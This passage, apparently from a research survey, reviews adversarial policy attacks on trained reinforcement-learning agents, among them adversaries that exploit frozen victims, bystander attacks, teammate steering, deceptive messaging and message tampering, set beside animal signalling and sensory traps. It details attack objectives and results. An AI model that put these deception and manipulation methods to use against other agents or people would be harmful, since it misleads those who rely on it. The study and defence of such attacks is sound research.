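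The explanation for the wins has held up better. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) repeated the blinding test with an adversary trained by the original method. The sighted runner won or drew 48% of its games against this adversary, while the blinded runner won or drew 97%. So even though this adversary won only about half its games against the sighted runner, it was winning them through what the runner saw.

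An adversary that learns only from wins and losses has to stumble on the victim's weak points. Wu and colleagues gave theirs a more direct signal. They trained one surrogate network to predict the victim's next observation, given what both players do, and another to predict the action the victim would take on seeing it. With these, the adversary can estimate what would have happened if it had moved differently. It earns a bonus of

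$$\lambda_t \Big( \lVert \hat a_{2,t+1} - a_{2,t+1} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat o_{2,t+1} - o_{2,t+1} \rVert_1 \Big),$$

where $a_{2,t+1}$ and $o_{2,t+1}$ are the victim's recorded action and observation, and the symbols with hats are the predictions for the alternative move. The bonus is largest when a small change in what the victim sees causes a large change in what it does. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises at moments when the victim's action depends heavily on the part of its input that shows the adversary, which the researchers estimate from the gradient of the surrogate policy.

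This raised the adversary's average win rate from about 50% to about 60% in You Shall Not Pass, and from 90% to 100% in a simulated version of Pong. The gain depended on the weighting, since the adversary did no better than with the original method when the weight was constant, and won only about 40% of games when the weights were random. Replacing the surrogate policy with the victim's real policy made almost no difference. The method requires more access than the original, because the attacker has to know what the victim observes as well as what it does.

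Guo and colleagues trained an adversary to maximise its own expected reward minus the victim's, $V_1 - V_2$, instead of its own reward alone. Many games are not strictly zero-sum. They may penalise both players for a draw, or award points along the way for things like destroying enemy units. In such games, an adversary trained only on its own reward can collect points without hurting the victim. In a zero-sum game, $V_2 = -V_1$, so the new objective is twice the original and makes no difference. In the strategy game StarCraft II, whose reward system is far from zero-sum, the new objective raised the adversary's win rate from 31% to 98%.

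A higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean more steering, however. Blinding the victim to this stronger adversary raised the victim's rate of wins and draws from 26% to 98% in You Shall Not Pass and from 14% to 94% in Kick and Defend, but only from 2% to 24% in StarCraft II. Guo and colleagues take the StarCraft result as a sign that their attack is stronger. It also means most of the adversary's advantage in that game didn't depend on the victim seeing it, so much of the improvement may come from ordinary good play.

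In Sumo Ants, their adversary won hardly any more games than one trained by the original method, but it won or drew about 88%. It forced draws by throwing itself to the ground, because the rules they used counted a game as a draw if a player fell before touching its opponent. Gleave and colleagues had removed this rule from their version. Falling deliberately would work against a victim with any policy. The researchers cite the blinding test as confirmation, since blinding barely changed the victim's result. But they counted draws as victim successes, so the measure would have stayed the same even if blinding had turned every draw into a win for the victim.

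In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023) address a different weakness. An adversary trained only on past games may learn little about how the victim behaves in situations those games did not cover. They therefore train an imitator of the victim alongside the adversary and use its forecasts of the victim's moves to guide the adversary's training. A second network is trained to distinguish the imitator's moves from the victim's, and the imitator gets a higher reward when this network fails. The imitator's reward also rises when the adversary does badly, so the adversary practises against an opponent somewhat tougher than the real victim.

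The imitator learns from games whose course depends on the adversary, and the adversary keeps changing. Bui and colleagues prove that if an imitator trains with one version of the adversary and then faces another, the loss in its performance is at most proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The imitator therefore stabilizes as the adversary does. In the four robot games, the researchers report higher rates of wins and draws than earlier methods achieved.

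In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write the adversary's reward function. In each round, GPT-4o proposed four reward functions, and the researchers briefly trained an adversary on each. GPT-4o then used the training records to choose the best one as the starting point for the next round. The process took four rounds and 32 calls to GPT-4o. In a second stage, a separate policy searched for *critical states*, moments when replacing the victim's action with a random one does the most damage. The adversary then earned a bonus, similar to that of Wu and colleagues, for changing the victim's behaviour at those moments.

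The table gives the share of games or drives in which each attack succeeded.

| Task | Gleave and colleagues' method | Guo and colleagues' method | Generated reward | Generated reward and critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| Merging onto a highway | 33% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
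| Leaving a highway | 28% | 41% | 51% | 55% |
| Cutting in from a ramp | 27% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

The reward that GPT-4o wrote for Sumo Humans includes points for standing upright, controlling the ring and gaining a physical advantage over the opponent. These are all part of good sumo, so some of the improvement may again come from better play. The bonus for critical states targets the victim more directly, and it also improved the two older methods by 4 to 8 percentage points. But to find those states, the attacker needs a copy of the game in which it can override the victim's actions. The attack therefore relies on more than behaviour, even if the finished adversary only moves its own body.

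### Retraining the victim

The obvious remedy for a fixed weakness is to train the victim against the adversary that exploits it. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the adversary's win rate dropped from over 85% to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. Another copy, trained against a mixture of the two opponents, also resisted the adversary and kept more of its original skill. The ordinary blocker still beat this copy in 57% of games, about ten percentage points more often than it had beaten the original runner.

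The researchers trained a new adversary against each retrained copy, and both new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had before the retraining. They also beat the original runner. Unlike the first adversary, they won by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. Retraining may therefore have made the runner harder to confuse, leaving physical interference as the easier way to win. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single victim in a single game.

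Wu and colleagues saw more severe forgetting of the same kind. After retraining, their runner won more than 95% of games against the adversary but only 16% against an ordinary blocker. They suspected that retraining against a mixture of opponents would prevent this, and results from Guo and colleagues support that idea. A runner they retrained on a mixture won or drew 93% of its games against the adversary and won 59% against an ordinary blocker, compared with 60% before retraining.

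How well retraining protected a victim also depended on which adversary it was retrained against. In StarCraft II, a victim retrained against the older, weaker kind of adversary won or drew only 4% of its games against the newer kind, while a victim retrained against the newer kind won or drew 99% of its games against the older.

### Harm from bystanders

In all these games, the adversary is the victim's opponent, so the victim has a reason to respond to it. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead used bystanders that take no part in the victim's task as adversaries (*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In StarCraft II, the victims fought an army run by the game's built-in program, while the attacker controlled neutral units that could not directly harm the victims. In a driving simulator, the attacker controlled other cars on the road.

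A neutral agent has no score of its own to maximise, and the researchers assume that it doesn't know the victims' rewards either. They rewarded neutral agents for signs of failure, such as damage to the victims and delays to their task, and set the weights by hand for each task. Because a neutral agent sees only part of the environment, they used a network with memory to estimate the reward at each step. The researchers trained it so that its estimates for an episode would add up to the final outcome, which is the only thing the attacker has to know. In a battle with eight soldiers on each side and two neutral agents, training took 2 million episodes with this method and 18 million with a conventional reward.

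The victims' win rate fell from 100% to 4% in a one-on-one fight and from 95% to 8% in the eight-a-side battle. On a simulated highway with three hostile cars and three victims, it fell from 100% to 12%. At an intersection with three hostile cars and one victim, it fell from 72% to 28%.

It is less clear how the bystanders did this. All neutral units moved at random while the victims were training, so units that moved with a purpose were new to the victims and could have misled their policies. But the bystanders could also have physically obstructed them. A soldier takes up space on the map, and three cars can block a road, which would make a victim run out of time however well it drove. None of the experiments blinded the victims to the neutral agents, so the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

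Here too, retraining made the victims play worse when they weren't under attack. On one StarCraft map, it raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

### Steering teammates towards chosen actions

None of the attacks so far in this section was designed to make the victim take a particular action. Gleave, Guo, Bui, Peng and their colleagues rewarded their adversaries for winning, for the difference between the players' rewards, or for signs that the victim was failing. Wu, Jiang and their colleagues added a bonus for making the victim depart from its usual action, whatever the victim did instead. The falling runner shows that an adversary can exploit a victim's responses, but nobody chose the fall in advance.

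*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* describes an attack in which the attacker chooses the actions of one agent in a team that learned to work together. The other agents have frozen policies and continue to treat that agent as a teammate. The attacker doesn't know their weights or rewards. It can see the full state of the environment during training, but once trained, it acts only on that agent's own observations.

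To reward the adversary for influence, the attacker has to measure it. A common measure is the *mutual information* between two agents' actions:

$$I(a_1; a_{2,i}) = H(a_{2,i}) - H(a_{2,i} \mid a_1).$$

Here $a_1$ is the adversary's action, $a_{2,i}$ is the next action of victim $i$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Both terms take the current state and the victims' current actions as given. The formula measures how much knowing the adversary's action helps predict the victim's next action. But the adversary can raise this number without influencing anyone, by fitting its own actions to what the victims were going to do anyway. For example, an intruder would score well if it waited to see which way the guard was shifting and then leaned the same way.

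The method therefore drops the second term, which is the one that rewards such copying. The first term alone would reward the adversary merely for making its victims unpredictable, so the method replaces it with a measure of how close each victim comes to a chosen action $a_i^*$. A surrogate model predicts each victim's next action. Let $\bar p_i$ be its predicted probabilities, averaged over the actions that the adversary's policy might take. If the victims choose from a list of separate actions, the adversary's bonus is

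$$-\sum_i \lVert \bar p_i - e_{a_i^*} \rVert_1 = -2\sum_i \big(1 - \bar p_i(a_i^*)\big),$$

where $e_{a_i^*}$ is the distribution that puts all the probability on the chosen action. The right-hand side shows that the bonus rises directly with the predicted probability of the chosen action, just as $J_{\text{action}}$ rises with its real probability. The adversary's total reward is its ordinary payoff plus this bonus times a weight. If the weight is zero, the method reduces to that of Gleave and colleagues.

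The adversary doesn't know in advance which victim actions would do the most harm. A second reinforcement learner, called an oracle, picks a target action for each victim at every time step and is rewarded with the adversary's payoff. The two learn together, so the oracle can adapt its targets to what the adversary can bring about. In one StarCraft battle, the oracle settled on specific actions for the victims that responded most to the adversary. It varied its targets more for a victim that responded less, in effect steering that victim away from its best action without favouring a particular alternative.

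The researchers compared the method with four others on six StarCraft II battles and six tasks in which several agents control parts of one robot's body. The method did the most damage in 10 of the 12. Removing either the one-way measure or the chosen actions weakened it. On the robot task used for this comparison, the two-way measure did worse than no influence bonus, probably because the adversary had learned to copy its victims.

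In a battle of ten soldiers against eleven, for example, the oracle at first favoured sending two of the victims north while others went directly east towards the enemy. The team split up, and the first to arrive faced the whole enemy force alone. Later, the oracle assigned different enemies to different victims, and the victims scattered their fire instead of destroying one enemy at a time. The victims did not always do what the oracle chose. A third victim kept moving east although the oracle favoured sending it west or keeping it still.

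The researchers also tried the attack on ten small wheeled robots whose task was to gather in one place. All the robots learned their policies in simulation and then kept them fixed. The adversary's payoff was the distance between the robots. In ten real trials of each method, the adversary earned a significantly higher payoff with this attack than with any of the others. It drove away under the other attacks and the remaining robots gathered as usual, whereas under this attack one of the victims left the group and joined it.

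Peng and colleagues object that the victims may fail just because they have lost a teammate. In their experiments, teams failed far more often when one member acted at random. This is a good reason not to attribute all of the damage to influence. But the competing attacks also took away a teammate, so the loss cannot explain why this attack did more harm. It also can't easily explain why a robot would leave the eight other victims to join the adversary.

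Like $J_{\text{action}}$, the bonus doesn't distinguish a victim that was steered from one that would have taken the chosen action anyway. Neither does the adversary's payoff, which is the measure used for the main results. To settle whether victims were steered, the researchers could replay the same situations with the adversary hidden from its teammates and count how often each teammate still takes the chosen action.

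## Can messages alone steer another agent?

A soldier or a car can block a victim's path as well as mislead the victim, and several of the experiments above could not separate the two effects. A dedicated communication channel removes this ambiguity. In the usual model, called *cheap talk*, sending a message does not itself change the state of the environment or anyone's reward. The message is only an extra input to the receiver, whose policy becomes $\pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2, m)$.

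A message can therefore help its sender only by changing what the receiver does. Suppose the guard from the first section carries a radio. If the guard ignores it, messages have no effect, but if the guard always follows directions sent over it, anyone with a transmitter can control the guard completely.

### Signalling and listening

Messages can steer an agent only if they change its behaviour. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, say that an agent shows *positive listening* if some message changes its behaviour. They distinguish this from *positive signalling*, which an agent shows if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. Either can occur without the other. For example, a guard that obeys random noise on its radio shows positive listening although nobody is signalling.

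One measure of signalling is *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the *causal influence of communication*, the mutual information between the message and the receiver's next action. The researcher finds the probabilities for this measure by changing only the message in each situation and recording how the receiver's action probabilities change. Suppose the radio message is "left" or "right" with equal probability, and the guard complies 90% of the time. Without knowing the message, we have one bit of uncertainty about the guard's step, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing the message reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the causal influence is 0.53 bits.

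The calculation has to be done separately for each situation. If the guard obeys the radio by day and does the opposite at night, every message affects its steps, but a count pooled over day and night would show no relation between messages and steps.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which both players see a table of payoffs that changes every round, exchange messages, and then act at the same time. In 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games, changing the message had practically no effect on the other agent. The messages did relate to the sender's own actions. Speaker consistency, which measures this relationship, reached 0.20 in the two-action game. It was still 0.20 when the researchers repeated the training with every message replaced by a random one before it arrived, but fell to 0.03 when separate networks produced the messages and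 the actions. The messages had matched the actions only because both came from the same internal layers.

A drop in reward after the channel is cut does not prove that an agent was listening to the messages. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail on an unfamiliar blank input even if the messages never contained anything useful. This objection mostly does not apply to the blinding tests on simulated robots, because the victims played better when blinded.

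### A self-interested agent in a trained team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when one member of a team that relies on messages starts to care only about its own reward. The agents moved on a grid, saw only their surroundings, and passed messages to others within range, which combined them and passed them on. Each message was a list of numbers that a network computed from the sender's observation. There were three tasks:

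- In coverage, six agents explore a map full of obstacles, and an agent earns a point for entering a cell that no agent has visited.
- Split coverage is similar, but only cells in the right half of the map earn points, and the agents start in the left half.
- In path planning, 16 agents cross a small warehouse to their own assigned goals. An agent earns a point for each step it spends at its goal, and two agents can't occupy the same cell.

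The researchers first trained the whole team to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. They then froze the team, replaced one member with a self-interested agent, and trained that agent's parameters $\theta_1$ with the gradient

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_j(a_j \mid o)\; A_1(s)\Big].$$

Here $o$ stands for all the agents' observations, and $A_1$ measures how much better than expected the self-interested agent did. The sum covers every agent $j$, including the teammates, because their action probabilities depend on the messages they receive and therefore on $\theta_1$. If a teammate's action was followed by an unusually high reward for the self-interested agent, the update changes the messages to make that action more likely. Computing this gradient requires white-box access to the teammates' networks during training.

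The table gives the average return per agent, first for the team and then for the self-interested agent.

| Task | Cooperative team only | Self-interested agent silent | Self-interested agent sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

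Being able to send messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128%, 229% and 112%. The silent agent's column also helps address the possibility, raised in the previous section, that a team might have failed just because it had lost a member. In path planning, the team's score fell by about 1 point per agent when it lost a cooperative member, and by another 19 because of the hostile messages.

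To learn what the agent was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter network to reconstruct a cooperative agent's observation from its message. In the examples they show, its precision was between 0.66 and 1.00 on the team's messages but between 0.11 and 0.32 on the self-interested agent's, from which it reconstructed false maps and goals. A second interpreter, trained on what each agent computed after combining all the messages, showed that the teammates' own estimates of which cells had been covered also became wrong. This suggests that the messages misled the teammates, whereas the low scores alone could also mean that the agent was using a code nobody could read.

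The agent learned to send false messages, without being rewarded for sending them, because the agents were competing for the same cells. When the researchers put it alone in one half of a divided map, still able to communicate with the team, its messages made no difference to either side's return.

When the team resumed training, it recovered most of its losses, and the self-interested agent then earned less than it had when silent. The researchers did not train both sides together, leaving that for future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a new self-interested agent could have exploited the retrained team. In the robot games, new adversaries did beat the retrained runner.

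### Altering messages between teammates

An attacker outside the team can also alter honest messages on their way to the receiver. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Rabinovich and colleagues (2021) trained a model to generate malicious messages and found that many leading methods for training communicating teams were vulnerable.

In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) used white-box access to choose which agent to attack, which of its incoming messages to alter, and when. One task was a road network with four junctions and up to 20 cars that could only stop or go. When the cars shared their raw observations, the researchers' own two attacks raised collisions from 0.14 per episode to between 12 and 18. When the cars instead used a small set of symbols whose meanings they had learned in training, none of the attacks tested raised collisions above 0.67 per episode.

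The learned symbols may be less secure than this suggests. Each symbol was a pair of numbers, both either $+1$ or $-1$. Turning one symbol into another means moving it a distance of at least 2, but the attacker could move a message by at most 1. An attacker who could replace a whole symbol might do much more damage.

The experiments also show that changing a victim's action may do little harm. When Standen and colleagues tested one of the older attacks on cars that shared observations, it changed the victim's action every time it was used, but collisions rose only from 0.14 to about 0.17. Presumably the attack came when stopping and going were about equally safe. In a navigation task, most attacks on a quarter of the time steps raised the team's reward, from 1.56 to as much as 2.04. According to the researchers, the team had settled on a mediocre policy, so a forced change of action was sometimes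 an improvement.

Defences against hostile messages mostly work on the receiving side. Xue and colleagues' method detects suspicious messages and tries to reconstruct the true ones. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) argues that such filters don't change how the team communicates, and uses adversarial training to do so. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) replaces the usual neural-network messages with symbolic ones designed to survive corruption.

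### Rewarding influence itself

All these senders and attackers were trying to gain something or to do damage. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead rewarded agents simply for changing what others do. An agent's reward is $\alpha e + \beta c$, where $e$ is its ordinary reward from the environment, $c$ is its influence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. For one influenced agent,

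$$c = D_{KL}\Big[\, p(a_2 \mid a_1, s_2) \,\Big\|\, \sum_{\tilde a_1} p(a_2 \mid \tilde a_1, s_2)\, p(\tilde a_1 \mid s_2) \Big].$$

The first distribution gives the other agent's action probabilities after what the influencer actually did. The second averages those probabilities over the *counterfactual* actions $\tilde a_1$ that the influencer might have taken instead. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and $s_2$ is the part of the state the other agent sees. With several other agents, the influencer's reward is the sum of their divergences. To reward influence through messages, the researchers replace the influencer's action in this calculation with its previous message.

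After a left lean, the first guard has a 90% chance of stepping left, compared with an average of 50% over both leans. The divergence is 0.53 bits, the same as the causal influence of the radio message above. In general, the average of $c$ is the mutual information between the influencer's choice and the other agent's action.

Jaques and colleagues tested this reward in two five-agent games in which agents earn one point per apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns no points. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. The numbers below are the group's total reward.

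| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a learned model of the other agents | 392 | 588 |

In one Cleanup run, an influencer learned to move only when it was going for an apple. Agents that couldn't see the apples could tell from its movements whether there were any. In the message version of Cleanup, the best results came from training the messages on influence alone, with no reward for collecting apples.

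The agents were therefore better off as a group, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that agents earn the reward for influence whether or not that influence benefits either side. An honest colleague and an intruder who lean in the same way have the same influence on the guard. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's actions might influence others in non-cooperative ways.

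They argue that messages are different because nothing forces a listener to act on them. The listener's own actions are trained only on reward from the environment, so it should learn to respond only to messages that help it. As evidence, they report that the agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These figures come from 100 training runs with different settings and random seeds, so part of the correlation may arise because agents that learned well were better at both using messages and collecting apples. A more direct test would be to scramble the messages to one listener during training and compare its reward.

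The argument also assumes that the listener is still learning. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's work, the teammates had learned to respond to messages that helped them, and because their policies were then frozen, they kept responding when the messages started to hurt them. Jaques and colleagues say their own result may depend on repeated interaction, in which an unreliable speaker loses its influence over time.

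### When both sides learn

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) studies how far the interests of a sender and receiver can conflict before communication fails, when both learn together. In the game, the sender sees a target on a circle and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and picks a point on the circle. The receiver's target lies $b$ degrees from the sender's, and each player's loss is the angle between the chosen point and their own target. At $b = 0$ the players have the same target, and at $b = 180$ one's gain is the other's loss. If the message carries no information, each player loses 90 on average.

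When messages came from a fixed vocabulary, the players transferred less information as the angle $b$ between their targets grew, and almost none from 120 degrees upward. The incentives explain much of this. If the sender reveals its target exactly and the receiver uses this to hit its own, the sender loses $b$. If the sender sends noise instead, it loses 90. Revealing the target is therefore better for the sender than noise at $b = 60$, but worse at $b = 120$.

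Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that communication can emerge only if both sides can benefit. This is partly a matter of definition, because they call a transfer of information *communication* only if both sides gain, and *manipulation* if one gains at the other's expense. They did find manipulation between learning agents. When the sender's message was a continuous number instead of a symbol, the receiver could often exploit the sender by working out its own target, even at $b = 120$ or 150, and the sender did worse than if it had sent noise.

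Their other evidence comes from a negotiation game in which two agents take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items. Without communication, the agent that moved first took nearly everything. The researchers then gave both agents a simple way to reveal or hide their proposals. The second mover revealed its proposals, while the first mover learned to hide its own completely. When they changed the rules so that both agents did badly without communication, both learned to use messages and earned more.

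These results are consistent with those on frozen teams, as the circle game can show. Suppose a receiver has trained with a sender that shares its target, and has learned to pick the point named in the message. Its policy is then frozen, and the sender is replaced by one whose target is 120 degrees away. The new sender names its own target and the receiver picks it, so the sender loses nothing and the receiver loses 120. The sender would control the receiver just as completely if their targets were 180 degrees apart, although two learning agents that far apart would have ended up exchanging no information. If the receiver resumes training, it can learn to correct for the 120 degrees or to ignore the message, much as the team of agents in Blumenkamp and Prorok's work recovered when it retrained.

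A learning receiver can still be misled some of the time. Lin and colleagues start from the *obedience constraint* in economics, which requires that following each recommendation be at least as good for the receiver, on average, as taking any other action. Suppose 30 of 90 job applicants are good, and an employer gains 1 from hiring a good applicant and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. With no information, it hires nobody. A recommender who wants as many hires as possible could recommend all 30 good applicants and 24 weak ones. The employer gains 6 by following this advice, so it has reason to keep listening, though honest advice would have earned it 30. If the recommender endorsed everyone, an employer that learns would stop listening, but one with a frozen policy of hiring whoever is recommended would lose 30.

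The receiver also has to learn to use the messages. Lin and colleagues point out that an untrained sender's messages are mostly random, so a receiver trained alongside it may learn to ignore the channel before the sender can send useful messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent did not face this problem, because its teammates had already learned to rely on messages when those messages were honest.

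## When does the induced action benefit both agents?

Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent used its teammates' learned responses against them, but triggering another agent's existing response can also benefit that agent. Both outcomes are common in animals, and computer models of signalling help explain when each occurs.

### Borrowed responses in animals

Many animals signal by imitating something others already respond to. Biologists call such a mating signal a *sensory trap*, because it triggers a response that evolved for another purpose, such as feeding or avoiding predators. An inherited response changes only over generations, so to an individual signaller it is close to a fixed policy. Natural selection takes the place of learning, because signals that produce a useful reaction become more common without any animal having to know why they work.

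Similar imitation outside courtship often harms the receiver. Cope and McBurney mention spiders that lure male moths by imitating the females' sex pheromone, and harmless moths that deter bats by imitating the sounds of toxic ones. *The Role of Sexual Selection in the Evolution of Chemical Signals* describes orchids that trick male insects into pollinating them by imitating the females' pheromones.

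Other cases are harder to classify. *Choosing a mate in a high predation environment* describes a group of crickets in which the male's mating call closely resembles the calls of the bats that hunt them. A female that hears it startles and vibrates her legs, which shakes the leaf she is standing on and lets the male find her. She reacts as if a bat were present, but her reaction also brings her a mate.

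*Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* (Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues, 2024) compares two fish in which such signals had different drawbacks. Male splitfins have a yellow band on the tail that looks like a damselfly larva, which females eat. Females that chase tail bands catch less real prey. They evolved to need a stronger stimulus before responding, and males evolved more conspicuous bands. Females eventually stopped treating the band as food, but they still seem to use it to judge males, because a conspicuous band is hard to produce.

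Sea lampreys breed in rivers, and they find suitable streams partly by following the smell of the larvae that live there. Mature males also release one of the attractive compounds in this smell, 3kPZS, and females that are ready to spawn follow it to the males' nests. Other lamprey species have the compound in their larval odour but don't use it as a mating signal, which suggests that the response to larvae came first.

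A female has at most about a week to find a mate before she dies, so a signal that shortens the search probably benefits her. She would lose time if she mistook larvae for males, since larvae live close to the spawning grounds. Spawning females use a second compound, PZS, to avoid this mistake. Larvae release more PZS than 3kPZS, while males release far less.

Fissette and colleagues tested whether females make the same distinction earlier, during migration. They released tagged females downstream of an island that splits a river into two channels, and recorded which channel each female entered. Females swam towards synthetic mixtures of the two compounds in either the larval or the male ratio, but showed no significant preference when each channel contained a different mixture. Females may never have needed to distinguish the ratios during migration, because a stream with males in it is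 probably a good place to spawn. But only 31 females made a choice in this comparison, too few to rule out a modest preference. The researchers also inferred the costs and benefits from the animals' behaviour rather than by counting offspring.

A courtship signal can help even a receiver that isn't looking for a mate. Chou and Backwell (2016), in *Why do ovigerous females approach courting males?*, studied fiddler crabs, whose males wave an enlarged claw to attract females. Females carrying eggs can't mate, but they still approach waving males when they have to cross the mudflat, probably because they can hide from predators in a male's burrow. Given two robotic claws at the same distance, 24 of 34 egg-carrying females approached the one that waved four times as fast, as did 35 of 44 females looking for mates. A faster wave is presumably easier to locate, which helps both groups.

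### Exaggerated stimuli

An animal may respond more strongly to an exaggerated imitation than to the real thing. Suppose a bird has to recognise its own species, whose tails are 4 units long, and ignore another species whose tails are 2 units long. It could do this fairly well by responding to a tail of length $x$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-2(x-3)})$, which is 0.88 for its own species and 0.12 for the other. The same rule gives a probability above 0.99 for a tail 6 units long. If no bird with such a tail has ever existed, natural selection could not have removed that response.

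Enquist and Arak explored this effect in 1993 with an early neural-network model of a receiver. According to Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, the network's input represented a male bird with a certain tail length, and the strength of its output represented the female's response. They trained it with a procedure that imitated natural selection. The trained networks responded more strongly to exaggerated tails, which suggested how a preference for extravagant males could begin. But networks this small lack many known properties of real visual systems, so the model is weak evidence about what happened in actual birds.

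A hidden preference also makes it easier for a new signal to spread. Nautilus' *The Mate Selection Trapdoor* explains that an ornament burdens its bearer from the start. If the preference already exists, the ornament also benefits its bearer from the start, rather than only after a mutation makes others like it.

*Conflict, Receiver Bias and the Evolution of Signal Form* (Arak and Enquist, 1995) extended this work to conflicts of interest between signaller and receiver, and among signallers competing for a response. In the paper's model, these conflicts strongly influenced the cost and form of the signals that evolved.

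In the same year, Krakauer and Johnstone's *The evolution of exploitation and honesty in animal communication* simulated signallers evolving alongside neural-network receivers. Each exploitable preference disappeared soon after signallers began to take advantage of it, but selection and random drift kept producing new ones. Exploitation also depended on some signals being honest. When sending signals did not reduce fitness, honesty broke down and receivers rapidly evolved to ignore the signals. Signallers then had fewer hidden preferences to exploit.

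### From cues and from coercion

Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, sets out three technical terms for the ways in which one animal's behaviour can affect another:

- A *cue* did not evolve to affect the receiver, but the receiver evolved to respond to it.
- *Coercion* evolved to affect the receiver, but the receiver's response did not evolve for that purpose.
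- A *signal* evolved to affect the receiver, and the receiver evolved to respond to it.

Coercion in this sense includes both a shove and a lure. If we replace evolution with learning, the false lean from the first section is also coercion, because the intruder learned to lean in order to move the guard, while the guard had learned its response from honest intruders.

Cues can develop into signals through *ritualization*. Dogs may at first have bared their teeth only because they were about to bite. Other dogs benefited from noticing this and retreating, and tooth-baring then evolved into a threat. Coercion can also develop into a signal, through *sensory manipulation*, in which the response comes first. For example, many male insects offer females prey in exchange for mating. This practice may have begun because females already wanted the prey.

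Ritualization seems to be a more common route than sensory manipulation. Smit's explanation is that an animal benefits immediately from reading a cue, but may gain nothing from responding to coercion. Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues found in a mathematical model that sensory manipulation requires stricter conditions (*How do communication systems emerge?*, 2012). They also showed that a population in which nobody interacts can be stable even when communication would benefit everyone.

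In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014) simulated agents that looked for food on a grid and could switch on a light. The light had no built-in meaning. Inherited settings determined how often an agent used its light, whether it did so on food, how often it moved, and whether it moved towards lights. When all these settings started at zero, communication never evolved within 1,000 generations in any of 500 runs. It could evolve if agents already lit up on food, as in ritualization, or already moved towards lights, as in sensory manipulation, and was more likely to evolve through ritualization.

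The researchers suspected that this was because movement helps an agent even without communication, since a moving agent sometimes finds food by chance. An agent gains nothing from its light until others respond. When they gave light use an equivalent benefit, the two routes no longer differed significantly. Agents could see only the lights of others with identical settings, so lying never benefited them. The simulation therefore tests how communication begins when agents' interests coincide, but not whether it would last if their interests conflicted.

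*The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (2023) reports a similar advantage for cues in simulated robots. The time a robot returned to the nest and the length of its stay began as accidental cues and evolved into signals about where food was. Amplitude-based signals, which would have required sender and receiver to change together, never evolved when the robots could use timing.

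Scott-Phillips and colleagues identify a third route to communication, in which people need no existing cue or response because they can make it obvious that they are trying to communicate. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (Blythe and Fisch, 2025) shows in a model that conventions can form even without feedback on whether a message was understood, provided that speaker and listener have sufficiently similar expectations about the likely topic.

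### Why two untrained agents can't get started

Cope and McBurney study agents that share all their rewards. Neither has any reason to mislead the other, but they may still fail to communicate. Suppose the speaker knows a hidden state $z$ and sends a message $m$, and the listener then takes an action $a$ worth $U(a \mid z)$ to both. The listener's expected payoff from an action is

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a \mid m)] = \sum_z P(z \mid m)\, U(a \mid z).$$

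An untrained speaker's messages are random, so $P(z \mid m) = P(z)$ and the listener gains nothing from attending to them. The speaker's expected payoff from a message, which the first section described in words, is

$$\mathbb{E}[U(m \mid z)] = \sum_a \pi_2(a \mid m)\, U(a \mid z).$$

An untrained listener takes each of its $|A|$ actions with probability $1/|A|$ after every message, so the speaker has no reason to prefer one message to another. Neither agent has any incentive to improve until the other does.

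This changes if some of the signals come from an outside source that already carries information, and the listener can't tell which ones. Let $P(S)$ be the share of signals from outside, and assume that both sources use each signal equally often. Then

$$P(z \mid m) = P(z \mid m, S)\,P(S) + P(z)\,\big(1 - P(S)\big).$$

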